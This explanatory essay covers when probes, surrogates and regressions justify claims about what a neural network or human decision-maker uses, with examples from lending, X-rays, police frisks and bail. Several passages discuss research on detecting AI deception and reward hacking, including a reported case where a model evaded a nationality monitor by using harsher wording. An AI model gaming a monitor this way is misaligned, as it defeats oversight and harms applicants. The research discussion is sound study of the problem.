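# When surrogate models and probes can justify claims about what a neural network uses

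## What it means for a network to use a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, into an output, such as a score, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers in those steps, often billions of them, until the outputs on example data come out right. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and reading the numbers one at a time seldom reveals it. Researchers therefore fit simpler models, such as surrogate models and probes, to find out what information the network relies on.

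A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short formula or a small decision tree, that a researcher fits to reproduce the network's outputs. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a feature from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. A probe therefore requires access to the inside of the network, while a surrogate does not. A feature is any property of an input or situation, such as an applicant's race, a patient's sex, or whether a statement is a lie. The researcher trains the probe on cases where the feature is already known and then checks it on cases not used in training.

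A surrogate that fits closely or a probe that predicts well does not establish that the network relies on the feature. People often conclude that it does, and they may be right. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) starts from an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (collecting the reward for a task by cheating on it) and from probes that detect the signal, but its title is a claim about what models know. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on a language model told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and concluded that such probes "detect intent". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked 186 claims in 50 papers about the insides of networks and found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the method supported. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad experiments, and one gap they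 list is the step from "a probe can decode it" to "the model computes with it".

### A lending network that never receives the group

Suppose a bank's network gives each applicant a score S = 2Z, where Z is an income-like variable, and the bank lends to everyone whose score is above a cutoff. A label G, which the network never receives, records whether each applicant belongs to group 0 or group 1. The two groups are equal in size, and Z is normally distributed in each with the same spread, averaging 0 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1.

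Does this network use group membership? At least five different claims hide in that question.

| Claim | Does it hold of the lending network? |
|---|---|
| Outputs differ by group | Yes. The average score is 1 point higher in group 1 |
| Outputs change when the input feature changes | No. G is not an input |
| The feature is decodable from activations | Yes, barely or almost perfectly, depending on the spread of Z |
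| An internal stand-in for the feature affects the output | Depends on what counts as a stand-in |
| The decision-maker applies a different standard to one group | No, if the standard is a value of Z. Unknown, if it is a chance of repayment |

If Z has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and the cutoff is S = 1, the bank lends to 50% of group 1 and about 31% of group 0. A crude surrogate that predicts the score from group membership alone accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.1 instead, the same surrogate accounts for about 86%. Someone who saw only the second fit would probably say that the network scores people by group, but its formula is still S = 2Z, and only the population of applicants has changed.

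For this network, the claim about changing the input is simpler. If the application form had a box for G that was not connected to the score, ticking it would not change the score. A related but different question is what score an applicant would have received if they had been born into the other group. The answer depends on whether membership affects income, which is a fact about the applicants' society, so studying the network cannot settle it.

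Decodability also depends on the population. With a standard deviation of 1, the best possible probe reading Z guesses the group correctly about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin flip. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is right more than 99% of the time. A second network, unlike the first, receives G, copies it into an activation, and then computes S = 2Z + 0 × G. A probe on that activation is always right, but the activation has no effect on any score. So the probe does better on an unused copy of G than on the quantity that produces the gap between the groups, at least when Z is widely spread. Probe accuracy would rank these two networks differently, although they give every applicant the same score and so produce the same gap.

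*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states both halves of this formally. One proposition is that activations can carry some information about a feature even though no readout reaches a given accuracy. The lending network is an example if the required accuracy is, say, 75%. The other proposition is that a readout can recover a feature from a classifier's activations even if the classifier's output stays the same whatever value the feature takes. The proof needs only a classifier that depends on some other variable, as the network with the idle copy does.

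Definitions matter most for the claim about an internal stand-in. Under the most useful definition, a network uses a feature if changing an internal quantity that tracks the feature changes the output. In the lending network, Z is associated with G, and raising Z by 1 raises the score by 2. The network therefore uses group membership if "tracks" means only "is associated with", but not if it means that the quantity carries group membership as distinct from income, because the network's only internal quantity is Z, which is income. Formal definitions of proxy use address this by requiring a minimum association and a minimum influence on the output, so whether the network counts as using the feature can depend on the spread of Z. Both readings are legitimate, but saying "the network uses race" in the loose sense misleads an audience that understands it in the strict sense.

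Medical imaging has the same ambiguity with real patients. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' race from chest X-rays. They measured success by the area under the curve, the chance that the network ranks a random member of the category above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, while the images gave 0.92 to 0.99 even among patients of similar body-mass index, which shows that the images contain information about race. Networks that nobody trained to recognise race also carry some of this information. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), readouts from three general-purpose image networks scored between 0.68 and 0.78 for race on one X-ray collection, and between 0.89 and 1.00 for sex. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) points out that earlier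 measurements of this kind don't show whether a disease prediction uses demographics at all. They also don't show whether any such use is a shortcut or reflects biology that the disease and the demographic trait share. An X-ray network that responds to signs of ageing may be like the lending network, with ageing in place of income.

The remaining claim is about standards. The bank applies the same formula and cutoff to everybody, so a given Z gets the same decision in both groups. But the example doesn't specify repayment rates. If applicants from group 0 repay more often than applicants from group 1 with the same Z, the bank is requiring group 0 applicants to be safer borrowers, and a lender might well call that a stricter standard. Outcome tests, which compare how often loans to each group turn out well, are meant to test only this claim, not the other four.

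### Representation, use and role

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The first, Information, requires that the activations carry information about the property, which a successful probe is enough to show. The second, Use, requires that the network use that information to perform its task. The third, Misrepresentation, requires that it be possible for the activations to represent the property incorrectly.

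Harding tests Use and Misrepresentation by changing the activations and observing the output. For Use, the change has to make probes for the property less certain while leaving probes for other properties largely unaffected, and the output must then get worse in the expected way. For example, a language model completing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural brings the two to 50% each, that is evidence of use. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance may have suffered, but the change has affected something other than number. For Misrepresentation, the change should improve the output. If a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb, changing them to mark a noun should improve the judgement.

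The lending network meets the Information criterion, but it is unclear whether it meets Use. Z is a single number, so nobody can remove what it reveals about the group without also altering what it reveals about income. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated in the training data, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. The Misrepresentation criterion provides slight evidence that Z represents income. A probe on Z would place a high earner from group 0 in group 1, and "correcting" the activation would mean lowering Z, which makes the score worse if income is what predicts repayment. This evidence is not conclusive, because Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

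A finer scale comes from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a review of research on networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. It separates six levels of claim:

1. Representation: some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a predictor that ignores them.
2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to a stated tolerance.
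3. Identification: the researcher recovers the actual directions along which the activations encode the features.
4. Functional substitution: the network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations.
5. Causal deployment: intervening on the feature moves behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the account predicts the results of interventions that played no part in building it.

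A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this list. A network can also meet a higher level without meeting the ones below it, since Shi and colleagues note that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to the required tolerance. In the lending network, when Z is widely spread, a linear readout recovers about 6% of the variation in G. This fails the accessibility level at any ordinary tolerance, yet the whole gap in scores passes through Z. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that a network treats two groups alike.

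Neuroscientists have encountered the gap between decoding and use in brains. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An intervention can show that a component affects the output without showing what the component does. If raising Z raises the score, Z is causally relevant, but it could represent either income or group.

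### Why deceptive intent is harder than race

All of this assumes that somebody knows each applicant's G. People dispute racial categories and how to record them, but a researcher can get a label from a form, a register or the applicant without using the network, then count the probe's errors and compare the groups. There is no such record of an intention to deceive.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) finds no consensus in artificial intelligence on a formal definition of intention, and recalls that the researchers who wrote a standard textbook on systems of interacting agents called the attempt "the road to hell". Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that researchers have to rely on proxies, either in a model's outputs or in its internals. The same deceptive-looking output can come from following an ambiguous instruction, from role-play, from a trained habit of finishing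 the task, or from a genuine internal goal.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses two coins to show how little a system's output establishes about the mechanism behind it. One coin decides whether a system announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system announces that it will trade and will not admit it. A behavioural definition of deceit counts these cases as deceitful, even though nothing in the system selects concealment for its effect on the user. Similarly, the lending network has a gap in outcomes without any rule about groups.

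*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A poker player's bluff qualifies. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining opens doors. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about beliefs and goals. An animal's goals are easy to guess (food, safety, mating), so its actions give some evidence of what it believes. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and its beliefs can shift with the prompt. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. If it then gave a false answer about its identity, it might not have been trying to cause a false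 belief.

Researchers who want labels anyway usually label something related, such as the instruction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the same kind of factual statement follows either "Pretend you are an honest person" or "Pretend you are a deceptive person", and the probe learns to distinguish the two conditions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how much such a label can differ from actual lying in a game where a model has reason to mislead a rival. If both instructions are equally common, the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" at the rate ½[(1 − a) + b], where a is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and b is how often it lies under the deceptive one. If a model never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one, the agreement is 80%. A probe that identified the instruction perfectly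 would still be wrong about lying in one case out of five, and lying is itself different from intending to deceive.

One system described by Smith and colleagues involves both kinds of feature. Its developers trained a language model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model came to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Nationality is in the data, so anyone can measure how the summaries vary with it. Smith and colleagues could not say without further investigation whether the model was deceiving the monitor or had merely learned to use harsher wording by reflex, although they thought the reflex more likely.

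## Regressing decisions on a protected attribute

When the data include a feature such as nationality or race, the easiest evidence to collect is a list of each person's group and the decision they received. A benchmark test compares how often each group receives the favourable decision, sometimes after adjusting for other differences between the groups. Researchers have run benchmark tests on lenders, employers, police forces and many other decision-makers. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give the example of comparing a bank's lending rates for Black and white applicants after adjusting for credit score, income and savings.

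American employers often use a version with no adjustment, the four-fifths rule. It flags a hiring practice if the selection rate of a disadvantaged group is less than 80% of the rate of an advantaged group. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim describe an employer that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 74%, which the rule flags. The lending network with widely spread incomes approves 31% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, a ratio of 62%, so the rule would flag it too, but the ratio doesn't show why the approval rates differ. Raghavan and Kim also point out that the rule is not a legal test of discrimination, and that it flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do.

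### What a missing variable does to the estimate

To explain a difference in scores between groups, researchers usually use regression, which fits a formula that predicts one quantity from several others. In a regression of scores on group membership and income, the coefficient on group membership is the predicted difference in score between two people with the same income but in different groups. This coefficient can be badly wrong if the researcher leaves out a variable that matters.

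Suppose that a network's score is S = βG + γZ, where β is the direct effect of group membership and γ is the effect of Z. A researcher who has no record of Z regresses S on G alone. Because G is either 0 or 1, the coefficient on G is just the average score in group 1 minus the average score in group 0:

(β + γ × average Z in group 1) − (γ × average Z in group 0) = β + γδ

Here δ is the difference in average Z between the groups, or equivalently the slope from regressing Z on G. The extra term γδ is the omitted-variable bias. *Long Story Short* (2021) calls the regression without Z "short" and the one with Z "long", so the bias is the short coefficient minus the long one. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarise it as the missing variable's "impact times its imbalance". The same formula holds when the regression contains other controls, as long as the researcher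 first removes the part of each variable that those controls explain.

In the lending network β is 0, γ is 2 and δ is 0.5, so the short coefficient is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. This looks like a large race effect, although the network never receives race as an input. The coefficient correctly describes the gap in average scores, but not how much the network adds to a score because of group membership. Data on more applicants would only make the estimate of the same wrong quantity more precise.

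Omitted variables can also hide discrimination. If the network's formula were S = 2Z − G, it would subtract one point from the score of every member of group 1. But the short coefficient would be −1 + 1 = 0, so a benchmark test without controls would show equal average scores for the two groups.

### When a control hides the disparity

Controlling for every available variable, which statisticians call a kitchen-sink regression, can cause the opposite error by hiding a real disparity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the United States Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. Black employees were less likely to have one, and the diploma had little to do with how well anyone did the job. The Court ruled against the company because of the requirement's effects, whatever its motive. A researcher who controlled for the diploma would be comparing Black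 and white employees with the same schooling, and would find no disparity. Ian Ayres, an economist and legal scholar, named this problem included-variable bias. By his argument, the diploma doesn't belong among the controls because requiring it is what produces the unfairness.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, base a simple model on *Griggs*. Half the employees are Black and half have a diploma, and ρ is the correlation between the two. Experience, E, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to both. Employees without a diploma are never promoted, and employees with one are promoted with probability E. A regression that controls for experience and the diploma, and lets the effect of experience depend on the diploma, gives a coefficient of 0 on race. If the regression controls for experience alone, the coefficient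 is ρ/2. For instance, if ρ is −0.4, 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have diplomas, and Black employees are on average 20 percentage points less likely to be promoted than white employees with the same experience.

Redlining works the same way. American lenders refused mortgages throughout neighbourhoods where minorities lived, regardless of evidence that individual applicants were creditworthy. If a lender refuses everybody in a neighbourhood, a regression that controls for neighbourhood compares Black applicants there with white applicants who were also refused, so the policy seems to have no racial effect.

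Whether these zeros are mistakes depends on the claim. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is acting with a discriminatory purpose, from disparate impact, which is an unjustified adverse effect on a group regardless of purpose. To investigate disparate treatment, a researcher asks whether group membership makes a difference after accounting for everything else the decision-maker considered, so the kitchen-sink regression is a reasonable start. Jung and colleagues note that a plaintiff usually also needs documentary evidence of motive. To investigate disparate impact, a researcher should control only for factors that would justify the decision.

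In the lending network, controlling for Z gives a coefficient of 0, which is the right answer about treatment. The answer about impact depends on whether Z predicts repayment. If it does so identically in both groups, the bank can justify the 19-point gap in approval rates. If Z has no bearing on repayment and everyone is equally likely to repay, nothing justifies the gap, even though the coefficient is still 0.

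### Adjusting for risk alone

Most real variables fall somewhere between these extremes. A diploma, for example, probably predicts job performance a little. Leaving it out of the regression ignores real information, but controlling for it treats any weight the employer gave it as justified. Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression, which replaces the list of controls with a single estimate of the outcome that the decision is supposed to depend on, such as the chance of repayment for a bank loan.

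Their first analysis covered 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. At each stop, officers decided whether to frisk the person, which means patting down their outer clothing for a weapon. Officers may do this only to protect themselves, so the relevant risk is the chance that the person is carrying a weapon.

In the first step, the researchers trained a machine-learning model on people whom officers had frisked in 2008 and 2009, using everything recorded before the frisk to predict whether it turned up a weapon. They then used the model to estimate the risk of every pedestrian stopped in 2010 and 2011, including those whom nobody frisked. In the second step, they regressed the decision to frisk on race and estimated risk:

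log-odds of a frisk = θ(race) + g(estimated risk)

The function g can be a straight line in the log-odds of risk, a set of bands, or a smooth curve. The difference in θ between two groups gives the ratio of their odds of a frisk at the same risk. The third step tests whether errors in the risk estimates could have produced the result.

Without any adjustment, officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The estimated odds relative to white pedestrians changed considerably with the controls:

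| Controls | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Nearly everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger than in the raw figures because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to be armed. The model estimated their average risk at 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. The kitchen-sink regression made the disparity smaller because it controlled for details such as "furtive movements", which hardly predict a weapon but which officers recorded more often for some racial groups.

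The researchers tested the method on ten million simulated stops, in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded details but not on race. The kitchen-sink regression gave similar frisk rates for all groups, correctly showing no difference in treatment by race. But because some of the details that influenced frisks were unrelated to risk, the true odds at equal risk were still 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, and risk-adjusted regression recovered both almost exactly. A large risk-adjusted disparity is evidence that a policy burdens a group more than risk justifies. It can arise from decisions that take no account of race, so it shouldn't be quoted as evidence that the decision-maker used race.

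A disparity between two groups can also reverse as risk changes, which a single coefficient doesn't show. In the real data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but the order switched at high risk. Which group fared worse overall therefore depends on how a researcher averages over levels of risk. Officers frisked both groups more often than white pedestrians at every level, so the direction of that comparison doesn't depend on the averaging.

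### How strong a hidden variable would have to be

Officers notice things that they don't write down. If they frisk people who give suspicious answers, those people are probably riskier than others with identical records whom they don't frisk. A model trained on frisks then overestimates the risk of the people who weren't frisked, which makes the adjusted disparity wrong too.

A researcher can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unrecorded variable would have to be to change the conclusion. The New York study adapted a method that the statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin published in 1983. The researcher imagines a hidden yes-or-no variable, such as having given a suspicious answer, and assumes values for how common it is in each group, how much it raises the odds of a frisk, and how much it raises the odds of finding a weapon. From these values and the recorded data,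 the researcher calculates what the disparity would be after accounting for the hidden variable, then repeats the calculation over a range of assumptions to find the lowest and highest results.

The study allowed the hidden variable to have any prevalence in each group and to triple both odds. To judge whether tripling was enough, the researchers deleted 20 variables about the circumstances of the stop from their artificial data and confirmed that the resulting range still contained the true disparity. For the real stops, even the lowest estimates implied that officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than white pedestrians of equal risk.

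A later version of the analysis requires an assumption only about the average difference between true and estimated risk, and it is easier to explain to a court. Under this version, the result is weaker in the precincts with the highest share of non-white stops, where an average error of 0.7 percentage points could reverse the sign of the disparity. That error would be large, since fewer than 2% of the people stopped are carrying weapons, but it is possible.

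Cinelli and Hazlett offer a method for linear regressions in general. They measure a hidden variable's strength by two shares: R²(Y), the share it explains of the variation in the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained, and R²(G), the share it explains of the variation in group membership that the other controls leave unexplained. The size of the bias is then

standard error × √(R²(Y) × R²(G) / (1 − R²(G)) × df)

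where the standard error belongs to the estimated coefficient and df, the degrees of freedom, is roughly the number of cases minus the number of coefficients. From this they derive a robustness value, the share that a hidden variable would have to explain of both quantities to bring the estimate to zero:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f is the coefficient divided by its standard error and by √df

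Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey in Darfur, where people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace, by 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. This could be because people in village centres were more likely to be injured and also had different attitudes. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the attitude score by about 0.4 to account for the whole effect. They think this is implausible because the villages are small and their centres and outskirts are much alike.

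The lending network shows the limits of such reassurance. With widely spread incomes, the short regression of score on group has a robustness value of about 22%. Income explains only 6% of the variation in group membership, well below that figure, but it explains all of the remaining variation in the score, which is just enough to account for the entire coefficient. With tightly clustered incomes, the robustness value rises to about 88%. Income still accounts for the entire coefficient, though a researcher might reasonably doubt that any hidden variable could be so strong. A high robustness value means that only a strong confounder could overturn the result, but the regression cannot establish whether one exists.

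One approach is to compare the hidden variable with a recorded one. In Darfur, for example, militias singled out women for sexual violence, so a researcher could argue that no hidden variable predicts injury within a village better than sex does. Cinelli and Hazlett show that such informal comparisons can mislead, and they derive formal bounds to replace them. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can give wrong conclusions about robustness when the recorded controls are correlated with the missing variable. Such correlation is normal in studies of discrimination, where income, schooling and neighbourhood are all related.

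### When the decision-maker is a network

A network computes its output from its inputs, and whoever runs it can store them all, whereas nobody can list everything a police officer saw. Omitted-variable bias can therefore be eliminated in principle when the decisions come from a network. If a regression includes every input in the correct form, the coefficient on an attribute that the network never receives is zero, because the inputs already account for the output.

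A lawyer bringing a disparate-impact claim needs even less. The claim requires the decisions and a defensible measure of risk, but not knowledge of how the network works inside. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) think many lawyers have it backwards when they argue that civil rights law cannot keep up with opaque algorithms. Human reasoning is opaque too, they argue, and disparate-impact law developed to judge decisions by their results.

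Controlling for the network's whole input would remove omitted-variable bias from claims about use, but it is hard in practice. A researcher can't give every pixel of an X-ray its own coefficient, and so might control for an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that summarises the image. Any information the embedding loses becomes an omitted variable again. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) shows, without assuming linearity, that the resulting bias has a bound with the same product form as Cinelli and Hazlett's formula. One factor depends on what the embedding loses about the attribute and the other on what it loses about the outcome, so an embedding causes no bias if it keeps everything relevant to the attribute or everything relevant to the outcome.

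A regression can also include every input and still have the wrong functional form. Suppose the bank lends to anyone with Z above 0.5, whatever their group. A researcher records Z and G for all the applicants and fits a linear regression to the lending decision, counting a loan as 1 and a refusal as 0. The correct coefficient on G is 0. The estimate is about 0.004 when Z has a standard deviation of 1, but about −0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.1. In the second case, members of group 1 appear about 50 percentage points less likely to get a loan than members of group 0 with the same Z.

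This happens because the formula allows only one slope for Z. Almost nobody in group 0 comes near the cutoff, so Z makes no difference to decisions in that group, but it makes a large difference in group 1. The fitted slope falls between the two, and it implies that the difference in average Z should raise the lending rate by about 100 percentage points. The actual difference is 50, and the coefficient on G offsets the excess. A formula with a step at the cutoff would remove the error. A similar disagreement about the shape of a formula arose over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts.

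A wrong formula doesn't always distort estimates this much. Jung and colleagues ran a deliberately misspecified linear regression on 100 artificial sets of police stops, and its estimates stayed close to the true disparities. Racial groups in those data overlap widely in risk, whereas the two groups of applicants hardly overlap in Z.

Lack of overlap between the groups is a problem even with a flexible formula. When Z has a standard deviation of 0.1, fewer than 1% of either group falls on the other group's side of the midpoint between their averages. Any comparison of similar applicants from different groups depends on those few people. In a regression with random noise, the correlation between Z and G also multiplies the variance of the coefficient on G by about 7. If an input such as postcode matched group membership exactly, many pairs of coefficients would fit the record equally well,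 so the effect of group membership could not be identified from past decisions.

A network can respond only to its inputs. This makes risk easier to estimate because, if no employee overrides the network, approved and refused applicants with the same inputs don't differ in some way that only the decision-maker noticed, such as a suspicious answer. But a network with a fixed cutoff never approves one applicant and refuses another with the same inputs. This makes risk harder to estimate because the bank has no repayment data for people below the cutoff and has to extrapolate their risk from the people above it.

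## Testing for bias by how decisions turn out

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test for discrimination, which compares how often positive decisions turn out well in each group. For loans, the test needs repayment data only for the people who received them. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has presumably been lending only to unusually safe Black applicants, which would mean it applies a stricter standard to them.

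The comparison is reversed for police searches, because being searched is a burden. The hit rate is the share of searches that find contraband, such as drugs or weapons. A lower hit rate for Black drivers suggests that officers search them on weaker evidence.

The test seems to avoid omitted-variable bias. If a loan officer notices that an applicant has a steady job but doesn't write it down, the officer can still use that information to choose borrowers, and the researcher only checks how those borrowers did. The test also doesn't require the groups to be equally creditworthy. If one group is poorer, fewer of its members will get loans, but those who only just qualify should repay as often as those who only just qualify in other groups. Becker argued that borrowers in each group should also repay equally often on average, but this need not be true.

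### Why average outcomes mislead

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example with two easily distinguishable types of driver in each racial group. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, so they find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers. An outcome test would suggest bias against Black drivers, although the officers apply the same threshold to both groups.

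This problem is called infra-marginality. The hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, most of whom may be far above it. In the lending network with widely spread incomes, approved applicants have an average Z of about 1.14 in group 0 and 1.30 in group 1. If repayment improves with Z in the same way in both groups, group 1's borrowers repay more often, and the bank seems to demand more of group 1 even though the threshold is the same.

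An outcome test can even point to the wrong victim, and adding a benchmark test doesn't always help. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with identical search rates and hit rates:

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Search threshold for red drivers | 30% | 30% |
| Search threshold for blue drivers | 35% | 25% |
| Search rates, red and blue | 71% and 64% | 71% and 64% |
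| Hit rates, red and blue | 39% and 44% | 39% and 44% |
| Group searched on weaker evidence | Red | Blue |

In both situations, officers search red drivers more often, and those searches find contraband less often. Both tests therefore suggest bias against red drivers, which is wrong in the second situation. The situations differ in the risk distribution, meaning how the estimated chance of carrying contraband is spread within a group. Blue drivers' chances are about twice as spread out in the second situation as in the first. More of them are clearly innocent, which lowers their search rate, and more are clearly suspicious, which raises their hit rate.

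Simoiu and colleagues think such differences in spread are quite ordinary. For example, if innocent members of a minority expect unfair treatment, they may act as nervously as guilty people, and officers will find it harder to tell the innocent from the guilty. Hit rates for deception probes can mislead for the same reason if lies are easier to recognise in one model than in another. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two situations would produce the same rates however many drivers the police stopped.

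### Estimating the thresholds with a model

Simoiu and colleagues' solution, the threshold test, estimates the thresholds and the risk distributions together. It assumes that each stopped driver has a chance p of carrying contraband, drawn from a beta distribution (a bell-shaped or skewed curve) specific to the driver's race and the police department. Officers search if p is above the department's threshold for that race, and they find contraband with probability p. The spread in p includes the effect of whatever officers noticed but didn't record, so the model doesn't need a separate variable for it.

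Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the average of p, its spread, and the threshold) but only two observed rates, the search rate and the hit rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. The threshold test reduces the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the average is the sum of a term for race and a term for department, on a log-odds scale, and that the spread has a similar form. It also assumes that departments resemble one another to some extent, so the estimates for departments with few stops draw partly on data from the rest.

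Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The estimates suggest that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on much weaker evidence than they did white drivers. The estimated threshold for searching Asian drivers is close to the one for white drivers, although the hit rate alone would suggest bias.

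In Raleigh, the simple outcome test and the threshold test point to bias against different groups. Officers there found contraband in 16% of their searches of Black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers, which would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test estimates search thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which would suggest bias against Black drivers. Under its model, the hit rate for Black drivers is higher despite the lower threshold because some of them were very likely to be carrying contraband. Search records support this explanation: stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeed much more often than others.

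How far we can trust these thresholds depends on the assumption about race and department terms. If Black and white drivers' risk differs in one way in Raleigh and in another way elsewhere, the assumption is false, and search and hit rates may not reveal it. Goel, who helped develop the threshold test, later wrote with Gaebler that its estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not identify them. The fitted model reproduces the observed search rates almost perfectly, but this is weak support because both situations in the red and blue example also reproduce the same rates.

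### Finding the people at the margin

A researcher can avoid modelling the whole risk distribution by finding people who only just received the decision. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, did this with bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia, who decide which defendants to release before trial. Courts there assign cases to them more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others.

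Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of white defendants and a lenient judge releases 70%. Before trial, police rearrest 15% of all white defendants assigned to the strict judge and 18% of those assigned to the lenient one. Defendants are assigned to judges at random, so the two groups are alike. The extra 10% whom the lenient judge releases must therefore account for the extra 3 percentage points of rearrests, which means that 30% of these marginal defendants are rearrested. The researcher repeats the calculation for Black defendants and compares the two rates. If marginal white defendants are more likely to be rearrested than marginal Black defendants, judges are taking bigger risks on white defendants.

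This calculation needs two assumptions besides random assignment. One is that the judge affects rearrests only by deciding on release. The other, called monotonicity, is that a lenient judge would release everyone whom a strict judge would release. If the judges disagree about who is dangerous, each may release people the other would detain, and we can't attribute the extra 3 points to marginal defendants. Leniency also varies in steps from judge to judge, so the "marginal" defendants, whom one judge would release and a stricter one would detain, are not all exactly at a threshold. Arnold and colleagues calculate that this could distort their main estimate by at most 1.1 percentage points.

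Arnold and colleagues found that marginal white defendants were about 22 or 23 percentage points more likely to be rearrested than marginal Black defendants, depending on the estimation method. An ordinary regression on the same data suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants. The gap does not show why judges were stricter with Black defendants, because disliking Black defendants and overestimating their risk would lead to the same decisions. Arnold and colleagues lean towards mistaken stereotypes as the explanation, partly because Black and white judges showed the same pattern and inexperienced judges showed more bias.

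Researchers also dispute whether a gap at the margin is racial bias. The economists Ivan Canay, Magne Mogstad and Jack Mountjoy pointed out that judges may weigh considerations other than risk. Suppose a judge tolerates a 30% risk of rearrest from defendants of either race who have jobs, because they would lose them in jail, and a 20% risk from those who don't. If 80% of marginal white defendants and 40% of marginal Black defendants have jobs, the marginal rearrest rates are 28% and 24%. The outcome test shows a gap even though the judge treats Black and white defendants with the same employment status and the same risk identically.

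Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replies by defining decisions as unbiased if the judge could have reached them by making accurate predictions, from race and any other information, and applying one cutoff to everybody. By this definition the judge in the example is biased, because no single cutoff on risk could produce those decisions. The disagreement is about the definition of bias, not the mathematics. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy ask whether race changes the judge's tolerance for risk when everything else is equal, while Hull asks whether the judge has applied one standard of risk.

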